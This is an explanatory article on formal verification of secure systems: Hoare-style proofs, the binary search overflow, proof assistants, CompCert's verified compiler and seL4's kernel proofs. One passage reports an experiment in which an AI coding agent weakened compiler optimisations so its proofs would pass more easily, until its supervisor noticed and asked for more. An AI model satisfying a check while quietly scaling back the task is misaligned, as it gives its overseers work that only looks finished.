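# Formal verification of secure systems: what has been proved, what it costs, and how far it extends to machine learning

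## What it means to prove a program correct

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program or piece of hardware behaves as a written description requires. Testing checks a program on some inputs, whereas a proof covers every input that the description allows. The idea goes back to the 1940s, but researchers have applied it fully to realistic compilers, operating-system kernels, distributed systems and cryptographic software only since about 2005. It is especially appealing in security because an attacker can search for an input that nobody tested.

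A *specification* is a precise written statement of what a program must do. A program has *functional correctness* if its behaviour always matches its specification. "Correct" is shorthand for "correct with respect to this specification, on this model of the machine".

### A worked example: binary search

Binary search finds a value, the key, in an ordered list. It compares the key with the middle element, discards the half that cannot contain the key, and repeats.

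```
low = 0
high = length(a) - 1
while low <= high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2          # rounded down
    if a[mid] < key:       low = mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > key:  high = mid - 1
    else:                  return mid
return "not found"
```

The *precondition* is what must hold before the program starts, which here is that the elements of `a` are in ascending order. The *postcondition* is what must hold when it ends. *Getting a Program Right (7)* states it for Meyer's version of the search: the result is a valid index of the array if and only if the key appears at that index. In 1969, the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare introduced a notation for joining the two in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. He wrote P{Q}R to mean that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q completes.

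Even a specification this short is easy to get wrong. A program that overwrote the first element with the key and returned 0 would satisfy the postcondition, so a full specification must also require that the array stay unchanged.

A loop can run any number of times, so instead of checking each pass separately, a proof uses an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that every pass preserves. For binary search, the invariant is that if the key occurs anywhere in the array, it occurs between positions `low` and `high`. This is true at the start because that range is the whole array. If `a[mid]` is smaller than the key, everything before `mid` is also too small, because the array is in ascending order. Moving `low` to `mid + 1` therefore cannot exclude the key. The argument for the other branch is symmetric. If the loop ends with `low` greater than `high`, the range is empty,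 so by the invariant the key is not in the array. Hoare's rule for loops justifies this reasoning: if P holds before the loop, and the loop body preserves P whenever the loop condition is true, then after the loop P still holds and the condition is false.

Hoare's rule does not establish that the loop stops. That takes a separate argument, in this case that the range gets strictly shorter on every pass. The rule also does not supply the invariant. Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012), in *Loop invariants*, call finding sound and useful invariants a continuing challenge, and much of the work of verification goes into it.

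The argument doesn't depend on `mid` being the middle, so any position between `low` and `high` would do. In another article in his Communications of the ACM series, Meyer points out that always choosing an end of the range gives sequential search, while choosing roughly the middle gives binary search. One can therefore prove an abstract algorithm once ("pick any position in the range") and then show that binary search only makes choices the abstract algorithm permits. That second step is a *refinement* proof, which shows that every behaviour of the detailed program is one the more abstract description allows. Large verifications stack several such layers. *seL4*, a paper on the proof of an operating-system kernel, explains that any Hoare-style property proved about the abstract model then also holds for the code. This doesn't cover some security questions, such as whether information leaks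 through covert channels, because the model may not be precise enough to express them.

### Mathematical integers and machine integers

The proof depends on `mid` lying between `low` and `high`. This always holds for mathematical integers, because the average of two numbers lies between them, but it can fail for computer integers, which have a limited range.

If an array has 1,500,000,001 elements and the key is in its upper half, the first pass sets `mid` to 750,000,000 and then `low` to 750,000,001. The next sum, `low + high`, is 2,250,000,001. A 32-bit signed integer cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1 (2,147,483,647), so in Java the sum wraps round to −2,044,967,295. Half of that is still negative, and the program crashes when it uses the result as an array index.

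*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reports that the binary search Bloch wrote for the standard Java library contained this overflow fault for about nine years before it broke someone's program. The version in Jon Bentley's *Programming Pearls*, which Bentley had both proved and tested, had the same fault for two decades. The fault appears only in arrays of around a billion elements, which nobody had in the 1980s. Meyer notes in Communications of the ACM that Bentley, after giving the proof, asked how one would show that the program was free of runtime errors, and included word overflow among them.

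Every step of Bentley's proof was valid for mathematical integers. The program ran on something else. A proof is always relative to a model of the machine, and Hoare had set this out in 1969 by describing three ways in which a computer might treat a sum that is too large:

- The operation has no result and the program never completes. P{Q}R then remains true of binary search, because it covers only runs that finish.
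- The result sticks at the largest representable number. The midpoint can then fall below `low`, and with the wrong array the search circles for ever.
- The result wraps round. Java uses a signed form of this. The crash does not strictly contradict P{Q}R, but it defeats the claim that the search always returns an answer. In C the overflow has no defined result at all, and the program may return anything.

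There are two ways to repair this. One is to change the code to `low + (high - low) / 2`, which is mathematically equal and never overflows. The other is to keep the code and strengthen the precondition, so that the theorem covers only arrays of at most 2³⁰ elements. Hoare recommended the second approach, stating the dependence as a precondition, wherever a proof depends on one machine's arithmetic. Repairs can be hard to get right. Bloch had to correct his published fix for C after a reader told him in 2008 that it relied on signed overflow, which the C standard leaves undefined.

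### Proof assistants and solver-based verifiers

Hoare's formal proof of a tiny division program took twelve lines, and he called it "excessively tedious". Proofs about real systems are many thousands of lines long, and people make mistakes in them, so software has to check them.

With a *proof assistant* such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle/HOL or Lean, a person writes both the theorem and the reasoning. For binary search, the reasoning involves induction over the passes of the loop, splitting into cases and applying lemmas about ordered lists. A small kernel checks each step against the rules of logic and rejects any that is invalid, so nobody needs to trust the person who wrote the proof or any program that helped. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) traces this design from Automath in 1967 through Coq in 1984 and Isabelle in 1986. If the reasoning is incomplete,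 the user sees the remaining goal, such as `low + high` ≤ 2³¹ − 1, and has to work out whether it is false or needs another lemma.

With a *solver-based verifier* such as Dafny, F*, Verus or SPARK, the user writes the precondition, postcondition and invariant into the code. The tool turns them into logical conditions, roughly the checks described above for the start, each branch and the end of the loop, and passes them to an automatic solver. If the solver succeeds, the user has no further proof to write. If it fails, the tool reports an error at a particular line, which may be caused by a real bug, an invariant that is too weak, or a true statement that the solver can't prove. For example, Hackage's *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch* gives the midpoint formula to a solver-backed Haskell library, which reports the position of the faulty addition and the message "SInt32 addition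 overflow".

In exchange for this convenience, a user of a solver-based verifier usually has to trust the translator that produces the conditions and the solver, both much larger programs than a proof assistant's kernel. Klein, in *Operating System Verification*, counts automatic provers among the tools that are trusted because they are carefully implemented, and adds that such tools assume a user who will not deliberately exploit their loopholes. In practice, the two kinds of tool overlap, since many proof assistants can call solvers and F* lets its users write proofs by hand when the solver fails.

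*Model checking* automatically explores every reachable state of a finite model, without needing an invariant from the user. *Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, 2026) places it at one end of a spectrum, where tools are automatic but can handle only certain properties and programs. At the other end are formal proofs, which can express any property in mathematics but require the user to do the proving. A model checker that tried binary search on every array of up to ten elements would miss an integer overflow that occurs only on very large arrays, unless its model also used a smaller machine word.

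Testing runs the program on the real machine, so it needs no model of the machine, but it covers only a sample of inputs. *seL4* gives the C fragment `if (x < y) z = x/y else z = y/x`. Two tests, with x = 4, y = 2 and with x = 8, y = 16, execute every line but miss the possible division by zero in each branch. The paper counts these two potential bugs, but on a 32-bit machine either branch can also overflow, because −2³¹ divided by −1 is 2³¹, one more than the largest integer. Testing all 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs would expose all these bugs, but it would take nearly 600 years at a billion tests a second.

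### The trusted base

The *trusted base* of a proof is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what people think it means: the specification, the model of the hardware, the proof checker, and any code the proof does not cover. For the repaired binary search, it contains the postcondition, the assumed rules of integer arithmetic, the compiler, the processor, and the verification tool. Security engineers use the similar term "trusted computing base" more narrowly, for the part of a running system that can bypass the system's protections.

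Klein identifies four places where a verification can go wrong. One is the proof itself, which machine checking has made the least worrying. The other three are translations from something informal into logic: from what users want to formal properties, from the intended design to the specification, and from the physical program to its model. Bentley's overflow was a failure of the last kind. People can shrink the trusted base, for example by proving the compiler correct, but they cannot eliminate it, because they can only prove theorems about a description of a transistor, not the transistor itself. The philosopher James Fetzer concluded in 1988 that program verification was impossible for this reason. Klein rightly replies that the same reasoning would rule out every science that models reality with mathematics. Fetzer's argument does show, however, that a claim of verification is incomplete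 without a list of assumptions.

### From Hoare's logic to verified systems

*How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces the field to Alan Turing's 1949 paper on checking a large routine, Robert Floyd's 1967 paper and Hoare's 1969 paper. Hoare expected the practice of proving programs correct to spread once proof techniques became more powerful, because errors were so expensive.

The first ambitious attempts to prove programs correct were in security. Several American projects of the 1970s tried to gather an operating system's protection mechanisms into a small "security kernel" and prove it correct. *Specification and Verification of the UCLA Unix Security Kernel* (Walker, Kemmerer and Popek, 1980) described one such effort, and Ford Aerospace's *KSOS Final Report* (1981) described another, a planned "provably secure replacement" for Unix. Klein concludes that formal methods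 promised much in that decade and failed to deliver. The projects seem to have failed because they lacked two advantages that existed by 2005, when Tuch, Klein and Heiser argued for another attempt in *OS Verification -- Now!*. By then, theorem provers had matured through use on real applications, and small kernels had become fast enough for people to want them.

Meanwhile, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) attacked the idea of proving programs correct. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read its proof, rephrase it, generalise it and use it. Publication alone is not enough, as Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture showed when it stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. Proofs about programs, they argued, are too long, shallow and dull for anyone to do this with them, so people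 will never come to believe them. They added that the step from an informal idea of what a program should do to a formal specification must itself be informal. Real software also changes constantly, and they saw no reason why a proof should still hold after a single line changed.

The journal printed replies that November under the heading *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). W. D. Maurer of George Washington University answered that machines can check the proofs, and that people already trust the code a compiler produces without reading it. He estimated that a computer of the day could verify the 1,907 pages of formulas in Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica* in under two hours. He also argued that when a program changes, the proofs of its unmodified subroutines still hold. He conceded that there is no way to prove what users want, and that his price of about $10,000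 for a two-page cheque-writing program made no commercial sense. De Millo and colleagues responded that nobody had objective evidence that proving programs worked as well as ad hoc testing.

Maurer's reply answers the argument about readers for the proof but not for the specification, which people must still read and judge. The critics had the stronger case on cost, since in 1979 they could say that nobody had verified a single working system. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who also wrote in that November, later complained in a note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979) that the paper had contrasted a reasonable engineering approach with a version of verification that only its most naive advocates held. The dispute has continued. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reported that the charge of overreach had come up again while an editor was preparing a volume of classic papers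 that included the critics' paper.

The kind of work the critics had asked for began to appear about 25 years after their paper. CompCert (2005) is an optimising C compiler with a proof in Rocq that compilation preserves a program's meaning. In 2009, seL4 became the first general-purpose operating-system kernel with a proof of functional correctness, written in Isabelle/HOL. miTLS (2013) is a working implementation of TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, with a proof of its cryptographic security. IronFleet (2015) used Dafny to verify distributed systems down to their running code, including a proof that they eventually respond.

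## Proving that a compiler preserves meaning: CompCert

The repaired binary search works only if the compiler correctly translates its source code into the processor's instructions. Most program proofs are about source code, so if the compiler is faulty, they may not hold for the program that actually runs. For instance, the version of the GCC compiler that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 translated a function testing whether 1 is greater than 255 into code that returned "true". *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives this as a representative example of the hundreds of compiler bugs it reports.

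CompCert's proof rules out most faults of this kind. Researchers published the first proof that a compiler was correct in 1967, but it covered only arithmetic expressions. CompCert extended the approach to a compiler that accepts a large subset of C and optimises programs, meaning that it rewrites them to run faster.

### The theorem and its condition

Leroy (2009), in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, defines a program's behaviour as what the outside world can observe. This is the sequence of its inputs and outputs, together with whether it finishes, runs for ever or "goes wrong". A program goes wrong when it performs an undefined operation, such as reading past the end of an array. The theorem, called *semantic preservation*, is then:

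```
for all S, C, and all B that are not "going wrong":
    if  Comp(S) = OK(C)  and  S has behaviour B,  then  C has behaviour B
```

Here S is the source program, C is the compiled program, and Comp(S) = OK(C) means that the compiler produced C without reporting an error.

The theorem excludes programs that go wrong, because requiring a compiler to preserve their behaviour would rule out useful optimisations. For example, if a program divides by zero and never uses the result, an optimising compiler may delete the division. The source program then goes wrong but the compiled program doesn't.

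To use the theorem, someone has to show that the source program never goes wrong. Binary search with the overflowing midpoint fails this condition. CompCert's definition of C, unlike the standard, gives signed overflow a result, so the addition is defined, but the program goes wrong when it uses the negative midpoint as an array index. The theorem then guarantees nothing about the compiled code. If a proof about the source rules out such errors, the compiled program meets every specification of observable behaviour that the source meets.

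Running time is not part of behaviour in this sense, so a compiled program could leak a secret through its timing without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also does not guarantee that the compiler is useful, since, as Leroy points out, a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it.

### Fourteen passes and one kind of diagram

The 2009 version of CompCert translates C into assembly code for the PowerPC processor in 14 passes, using eight intermediate languages. The early passes simplify C's loops and make its type-dependent operations explicit. Most optimisation happens in the middle passes, which work on a graph of simple instructions that use an unlimited supply of temporary variables. Later passes assign those variables to the processor's registers, arrange the instructions in a sequence, lay out the memory that each function needs, and produce assembly code.

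Each of these languages has a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what its programs do. There are unusually many languages because it was easier to treat each small variation as a separate one. If two passes each preserve meaning, running one after the other does too, so Leroy's team could prove the passes separately. Leroy describes the compilation methods as textbook technology from the early 1990s. The team wrote the verified passes as functions in Rocq, where it could prove properties of them directly, and then used Rocq to convert them to the programming language OCaml to produce a runnable compiler. The whole development came to 42,000 lines, 76% of them correctness proof, and took about three person-years.

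The proof of each pass rests on a *simulation diagram*. A state of a running program consists of its current position, the values of its variables and the contents of memory. The person writing the proof chooses a relation, written ~, between states of the original program and states of the transformed one, and then proves that every step preserves it:

```
   S1  ---- ~ ----  S1'
   |                |
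   | t              | t
   v                v
   S2  ---- ~ ----  S2'
```

If S1 and S1' are related, and the original program steps from S1 to S2 with input or output t, then the transformed program must be able to step from S1' to some S2' with the same t, and S2 and S2' must be related. The relation is an invariant like the one for binary search, except that it connects two programs. If the starting states are related, the transformed program can match the original step by step. The compiled program is deterministic, so this matching run is its only run.

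Take constant propagation, an optimisation that works out which variables have known values and computes with them in advance. An analysis of this three-line program finds that `x` is 6 when line 2 starts, so the pass replaces the multiplication by its result:

| Line | Original | Transformed | What the analysis claims afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `x = 6` | `x = 6` | `x` is 6 |
| 2 | `y = x * 7` | `y = 42` | `x` is 6, `y` is 42 |
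| 3 | `print(y)` | `print(y)` | `x` is 6, `y` is 42 |

Two states are related if both programs are at the same line with the same variables and memory, and the values of the variables agree with the analysis. Line 1 sets `x` to 6 in both programs, which agrees with the analysis. At line 2 the original program reads `x`, which must be 6 because the states are related, so it stores 42. The transformed program also stores 42. At line 3 both programs print 42, which is the same output t, and the states are still related.

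Without the agreement with the analysis, the proof would have to consider a state at line 2 in which `x` is 9, where the original program stores 63 and the transformed one stores 42. Such a state could occur if another part of the program set `x` to 9 and then jumped to line 2. A correct analysis would then mark `x` as unknown at line 2, and the pass would leave the multiplication unchanged. If the analysis overlooked the jump, the diagram would not hold at the jump, and the proof could not be completed. CompCert's proof makes this argument once for each kind of instruction, so it covers all programs.

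Some passes delete instructions, so a step of the original program may match no step in the compiled one. If the diagram allowed this without limit, a compiler could turn an endless loop into a program that does nothing. The proof therefore defines a natural number that decreases at each unmatched step. Because this number cannot decrease forever, the compiled program must eventually take a step too.

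### Proving the pass or checking its output

A compiler can also use an unverified pass and check its result on every run. This is called *translation validation*, or credible compilation. If the checker has been proved to accept only correct translations, and the compiler stops with an error whenever the checker rejects a translation, the pass and checker together satisfy the same theorem as a fully verified pass. The drawbacks are that every compilation includes a check, and that the checker may reject a correct translation because it can't establish that it is correct.

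CompCert uses this method for the central step of register allocation. A processor has few registers, so the compiler must decide which temporary variables can share one. Two variables conflict if the program still needs both values at the same point. The compiler builds a graph that joins each conflicting pair, then gives each variable a "colour", which stands for a register or a memory slot. Joined variables must get different colours. Good colouring algorithms are intricate and hard to prove correct, but a finished colouring is easy to check. Leroy's team therefore wrote the colouring algorithm in ordinary OCaml, without a proof, and proved a small checker correct in Rocq. The checker confirms that no two conflicting variables share a register or memory slot, that no variable occupies a register it conflicts with, and that integers and floating-point numbers go to locations of the right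 kind.

The relation in the simulation diagram for this pass requires a variable to equal the contents of its assigned register only if the program may still read the variable's current value. Requiring this of every variable would prevent variables from sharing registers.

The choice between the two methods has mostly been a matter of judgement. Rinard (2026), in *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, compared them quantitatively by having an AI coding agent build the same three optimisations both ways. The agent, Claude Opus 4.7, worked in Lean on Axon, an agent-written compiler for a small Fortran-like language. The optimisations were removing code that can never run, removing assignments whose values are never read, and constant propagation. In the checked versions, the optimisation also produced a certificate stating how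 the variables of the original and optimised programs correspond, much like the relation in a simulation diagram, and a verified checker examined the certificate.

| Optimisation | Method | Sessions | Agent's active time | New tokens | Lines of proof added | Supervisor's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable code | Checked | 1 | 0 h 18 min | 0.49 million | 0 | 1 |
| Unreachable code | Proved | 8 | 5 h 58 min | 12.27 million | 4,348 | 21 |
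| Unreachable code and dead assignments | Checked | 4 | 1 h 05 min | 1.86 million | 0 | 7 |
| Unreachable code and dead assignments | Proved | 14 | 8 h 11 min | 16.35 million | 8,158 | 37 |
| Constant propagation | Checked | 3 | 1 h 10 min | 1.75 million | 0 | 15 |
| Constant propagation | Proved | 15 | 9 h 40 min | 17.86 million | 6,131 | 59 |

The proved versions took 8 to 20 times as much of the agent's time. That somewhat overstates the difference, because the checker needed changes, with proofs, before it would accept some correct certificates. Including that work lowers the ratios to between 3.5 and 4.3. Axon already had a verified checker when the experiment began, and a team without one would have to build it.

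The agent repeatedly made the proofs easier by weakening the optimisations. It replaced unreachable instructions with halt instructions instead of removing them, and at one stage it handled only three of the nine kinds of assignment. The weaker optimisations still preserved semantics, as would a pass that changes nothing, so the supervisor had to notice the weakness and ask for more. The agent also chose slow algorithms that were easier to reason about. Replacing one of them made the analysis for dead assignments 35 to 393 times faster on the test programs.

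The final proved optimisations were still slower than the unverified code in the checked versions. On the largest of 24 numerical test programs, proved constant propagation took about 166 times as long. But a checked version also has to generate and check its certificate. With Rinard's timings for those steps added, proved constant propagation was faster on 13 of the 24 programs, mostly the small ones, and about ten times slower on the largest. For removing unreachable code and dead assignments together, the proved version was faster on 23 of the 24. The experiment involved one agent with one supervisor on three simple optimisations, and Rinard expects the gap in effort to be wider for harder ones such as register allocation. The results support CompCert's practice of proving simple passes and checking the output of complicated ones.

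### Testing compilers with random programs

Yang and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that independently tests whether CompCert's proof made a difference. It generates random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers, runs the results and compares checksums of the variables' final values. If one compiler's version gives a different checksum from the others, that compiler probably miscompiled the program.

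The comparison is fair only if each test program has a single correct meaning. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose among several options. Csmith avoids both by analysing each program during generation and adding run-time checks, such as those around arithmetic that might overflow. Its programs therefore meet the condition in CompCert's theorem.

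Over three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. GCC's developers gave 25 of them the highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler the team tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in parts that had no proof.

CompCert's developers fixed those bugs. The other compilers all had bugs in the middle passes, where most optimisation takes place, but CompCert had none there. In a passage of their paper quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), Yang and colleagues add that they spent about six years of processor time testing the early-2011 development version without finding any wrong code.

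This is good evidence that the proof worked, although Csmith at that time generated no floating-point arithmetic, strings, recursion or function pointers. Differences between compilers have also become harder to detect by random testing. Two later runs, each of a million random programs, found no faults in CompCert and only one in GCC. Testing can apparently make mainstream compilers largely reliable on the kinds of program that Csmith generates, but CompCert's theorem also covers the kinds it doesn't generate.

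### What CompCert trusts

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviewed everything that could still make CompCert produce wrong code, and the faults people had found.

| Trusted part | Known faults |
|---|---|
| Rocq's kernel | About one critical bug a year in Rocq, but no known fault in CompCert as a result |
| The conversion from Rocq to OCaml, and the OCaml compiler | None known to affect CompCert |
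| The formal definition of C, and the unverified steps that prepare source code for the verified passes | Two bugs in rare cases, including one that gave an array the wrong size when two variables had the same name |
| The formal definition of each processor's assembly language | A few subtle errors |
| The code that expands compound instructions and prints assembly text | Most of the bugs |
| The assembler and linker, which come from other suppliers | None listed |
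| The conventions for calling code from other compilers, and the system's memory allocator | None listed, though CompCert assumes that the allocator never runs out of memory |

They found no bugs in the verified parts of CompCert. The worst bug they found in the unverified parts affected the instruction that copies a block of memory. A mistaken test for whether two registers were the same made CompCert generate wrong code on four processor families, and no tool gave a warning. Another bug made CompCert print the arguments of a rarely used arithmetic instruction in the wrong order.

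An error in the definition of assembly language can be harmless until the compiler changes. CompCert's definitions for several processors failed to record that compound instructions overwrite certain registers. This did no harm because CompCert kept nothing important in those registers. But someone could have added an optimisation that stored needed values there, proved it correct against the faulty definition, and shipped a compiler that generated wrong code.

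Monniaux and Boulmé observe that academics give much attention to the conversion from Rocq to OCaml, where nobody has found a relevant bug, while ordinary systematic testing would have caught most of the real bugs. They also say that CompCert has many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than usual compilers. CompCert's smaller size and user base probably explain part of that gap, but they less easily explain where its bugs occur.

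A proof about source code can be hard to combine with CompCert's proof because the two may define C differently. Gernot Heiser, the lead designer of seL4, gives this as a reason for not relying on CompCert. CompCert and the seL4 proofs also use different logics. He considers it safer to compile the kernel with GCC and validate the output.

### Speed and present use

In 2009, Leroy compared CompCert with GCC 4.0.1 on a set of programs he called too small for definitive conclusions. CompCert's code ran more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code, but 7% slower than GCC's code at the first optimisation level and 12% slower than at the second. CompCert still lacks some optimisations that other compilers have, because each new one needs a proof or a verified checker, so the gap with a current GCC may well be wider.

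CompCert's users are mainly in industries where a wrong instruction could be dangerous. AbsInt sells commercial releases, along with Valex, a tool that checks the final binary against CompCert's output and so covers the assembler and linker. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes CompCert's use at Framatome, a French nuclear company, in a platform for systems that shut down and control reactors. Engineers draw a diagram of connected function blocks, and a generator turns it into C. A separate program, which shares no source code with the generator, then checks that the C contains exactly the blocks and connections in the diagram and runs them in a permissible order. CompCert compiles the code only after this check. Framatome avoids the CompCert extensions that have no proof, and it still tests the complete system.

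The generated C spends much of its time copying small data structures, which CompCert does badly. CompCert keeps each copy as a single instruction through all its passes, without optimising it, and unverified code expands it at the end. The four-processor bug was in the same kind of instruction. Berard and Kreckel report a remedy in Chamois-CompCert, a research version of the compiler. Unverified code merges neighbouring copies, a verified checker examines the result, and a fully proved pass then breaks the merged copies into simple ones.

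On 82 reactor-control processors, the functions that read in input signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average, and 1.90 times as fast once the generator also sorted its variables to match. The change also shrinks the trusted base, because it replaces the complicated unverified expansion with a much simpler one. Framatome still has practical and administrative work to do before it can add the improvement to its product.

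## Proving an operating-system kernel: seL4

A correct program, correctly compiled, can still fail if other software on the same machine overwrites its memory. The operating system's kernel is meant to prevent this. It runs in the processor's privileged mode, where the hardware places no limits on code, so one bug anywhere in the kernel can do any amount of damage. A conventional kernel such as Linux has millions of lines of code, including file systems, network code and device drivers. A *microkernel* keeps only the parts that need privileged mode. It shares the processor among threads (separate streams of execution), controls which memory each program can reach, and passes messages and interrupts. Everything else runs as ordinary programs, which the kernel can confine.

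seL4 is a microkernel of about 10,000 lines, which a team in Sydney wrote with proof in mind. Programs act on things through *capabilities*, tokens that each identify an object, such as a thread or a block of memory, and carry certain rights over it. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, list six system calls, the requests that a program can make to the kernel. Five of them require a capability, and the sixth just gives up the processor.

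Although the kernel is small, its parts depend heavily on each other, so the team chose designs that would make the proof easier. Most system calls first check their arguments without changing anything, then do the work in a phase that cannot fail, so the kernel never has to undo a half-finished operation. Interrupts stay off while the kernel runs, except at a few chosen points where it looks for waiting ones. If an interrupt is waiting, the kernel handles it and then restarts the original call from the argument checks. The kernel contains only one device driver, for the timer. It also never allocates memory on its own, so a program that creates a new kernel object must supply the memory for it.

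### From specification to machine code

The proof connects four descriptions of the kernel, each of which refines the one above it.

| Description | What it contains | How the team linked it to the description above |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | The effect of every system call, including the binary format of its arguments | – |
| Executable specification | The data structures and algorithms | Proof by hand in Isabelle/HOL |
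| C code | The kernel that developers compile | Proof by hand in Isabelle/HOL |
| Machine code | The compiled and linked binary | Automatic proof, using Isabelle/HOL, a related proof assistant called HOL4, and two solvers |

The executable specification began as a prototype in the programming language Haskell. Kernel developers could run real programs on it in a simulator, while a tool translated it into Isabelle/HOL for the people writing proofs. The proof doesn't depend on that translation being correct, because it is about the tool's output rather than the Haskell. The developers then rewrote the kernel by hand in C for speed.

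The scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, shows how the first two levels differ:

```
abstract:     run any runnable thread, or the idle thread

executable:   for each priority, highest first:
                  go through that priority's queue
                  remove threads that are not runnable
                  run the first one that is
              if no queue has a runnable thread, run the idle thread
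```

The abstract version of the scheduler may choose any runnable thread, while the executable version uses queues to find one. To prove refinement, the team had to show that any thread found through the queues is runnable. The queues duplicate information already stored in the threads, so the proof depends on an invariant that the two copies agree.

The abstract version would also permit a scheduler that always ran the idle thread. The top-level theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that high-priority threads run first. That guarantee comes from the theorem linking the C code to the executable specification, which fixes the scheduling order.

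The proofs use a simulation diagram like CompCert's, but in the opposite direction. The abstract kernel allows many possible runs, and the more detailed kernel need not produce all of them. The proofs therefore show that each step of the more detailed kernel has a matching abstract step.

In the model, programs outside the kernel can make any change to any memory they can access. The proof therefore covers every program that could run on seL4, including malicious ones.

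At the C level, the team modelled memory as a function from addresses to bytes and derived C's types and structures from that. They wrote the kernel in a large subset of C that excludes features such as `goto`, calls through function pointers, and taking the address of a local variable. For every pointer access, they had to prove that the pointer was valid and correctly aligned. Even the abstract specification mostly uses 32-bit words instead of mathematical integers, so it does not hide the kind of overflow that broke binary search.

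One part of the C code, the *fast path*, does not follow the structure of the specification. It is a hand-tuned version of the most common kind of message passing. When a server replies to one request and waits for the next, the ordinary code sends the reply first and then looks up the capability it needs for waiting. The fast path does all its lookups at the start. To show that this order makes no difference, the team identified the part of the kernel's state that the lookup depends on and proved that sending a reply does not change it. The proof for the fast path's 287 lines of C is 5,913 lines long.

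### Checking the compiler's output

For the last link, the team first tried compiling seL4 with CompCert, but the resulting kernel crashed. The fault lay in the instructions for the linker, the program that joins compiled pieces together, which relied on GCC behavior that the C standard does not guarantee. A less visible problem was that the two projects defined C differently. seL4 deliberately converts integers to pointers, and as the team understood it, CompCert's theorem does not cover such conversions.

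The seL4 researchers turned to translation validation of GCC's output. One tool takes the machine code of each function and derives a logical description of what it does, using a model of the ARM processor that had been tested extensively against real chips. A second tool converts that description and the C function into the same simple graph language, and the solvers Z3 and Sonolar check that the machine code refines the C. For loops, the tool looks for points where the two versions can be lined up and uses induction over visits to those points. It can also use facts about the kernel's memory established by the earlier proofs, so it can handle code that departs from the C standard.

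By 2014 this worked for all the C functions in the original proof at GCC's first optimisation level. At the second level, which developers normally use for seL4, it worked for 214 of 266 functions. Most of the others were short routines that control the hardware directly, or functions into which the compiler had merged such routines. Because the solvers are outside Isabelle/HOL, this link has a larger trusted base than the links above it, but a much smaller one than GCC and its linker.

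### Invariants and the deletion of objects

Most of the work went into proving invariants, of which there were more than 150. In the proof linking the executable and abstract specifications, the refinement argument took at most a fifth of the effort. Some invariants are simple, such as that no two kernel objects overlap in memory, while the hardest ones justify shortcuts in the code.

Deleting objects is a good example. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, it must be sure that nothing still refers to the objects there. Searching the whole system would be slow. Instead, seL4 keeps a tree that records which capabilities came from which others, and checks only whether the capability for the block has any descendants. This takes a single comparison of pointers. It is safe because of these invariants:

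1. If an object contains references to other objects, a capability to it exists somewhere.
2. If one capability for raw memory covers part of the region that another covers, it is a descendant of that other one.
3. If a capability points to an object inside a region of raw memory, it is a descendant of the capability for that region.
4. If object x refers to object y, then y contains a reference that leads back to x.

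If the capability for the block has no descendants, the third invariant implies that no capability points to an object in the block. The first then implies that no object there contains references. Nothing elsewhere can still refer to one of those objects, because the fourth invariant would require the object to contain a reference back. The second invariant rules out another raw-memory capability for part of the same block, so the block is free to reuse. The team then had to prove that deletion preserves all four invariants, along with the other invariants.

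### The security theorems

Functional correctness would be little comfort if the specification itself described an insecure kernel. Reading the specification is not a reliable way to find out, so the team proved that it enforces a security policy. The policy is a graph. Its nodes are the components of a system, and its edges state what each component may do to the others, such as write to their memory or send them messages. There are three main theorems:

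- *Authority confinement*: no component can acquire authority that the graph does not give it.
- *Integrity*: a component can change only what the graph allows it to change.
- *Confidentiality*: a component can learn only what the graph allows it to learn.

The confidentiality theorem is a *noninterference* result, meaning that one component's actions cannot affect what another, unauthorised component observes. If two runs of the system look identical to an observer at the start and differ only in data that the graph does not allow to reach that observer, they continue to look identical to it. The version for seL4 is *intransitive*, so a policy can let information pass from A to B and from B to C while forbidding a direct flow from A to C. This suits a system in which B encrypts A's data before C sends it over a network.

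Integrity and confidentiality together also imply that an isolated component cannot use up another's memory or other resources. The team separately checked whether the kernel responds in time, using an automatic analysis of the binary's worst-case running time.

These guarantees depend on how the system is set up. The seL4 Foundation's page *seL4 Proofs* gives two conditions. For integrity, components that are meant to be isolated must not have write access to each other. Confidentiality holds only between *domains*, which are groups of threads that the kernel schedules separately. To reduce the chance of mistakes, a developer can describe the intended capabilities in the capDL language. On supported configurations, a verified program then sets up the system to match the description.

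Klein and colleagues estimate that proving these theorems on the abstract specification instead of the C code cut the effort by at least a factor of ten. Integrity can be written as a Hoare triple: if the state agrees with the policy before a system call, only permitted things have changed afterwards. Refinement preserves properties of this form, so integrity also holds for the C code. The people proving it could therefore treat the record of capabilities as a tree and ignore the linked list that represents it in C. The saving was possible only because the refinement proof already existed.

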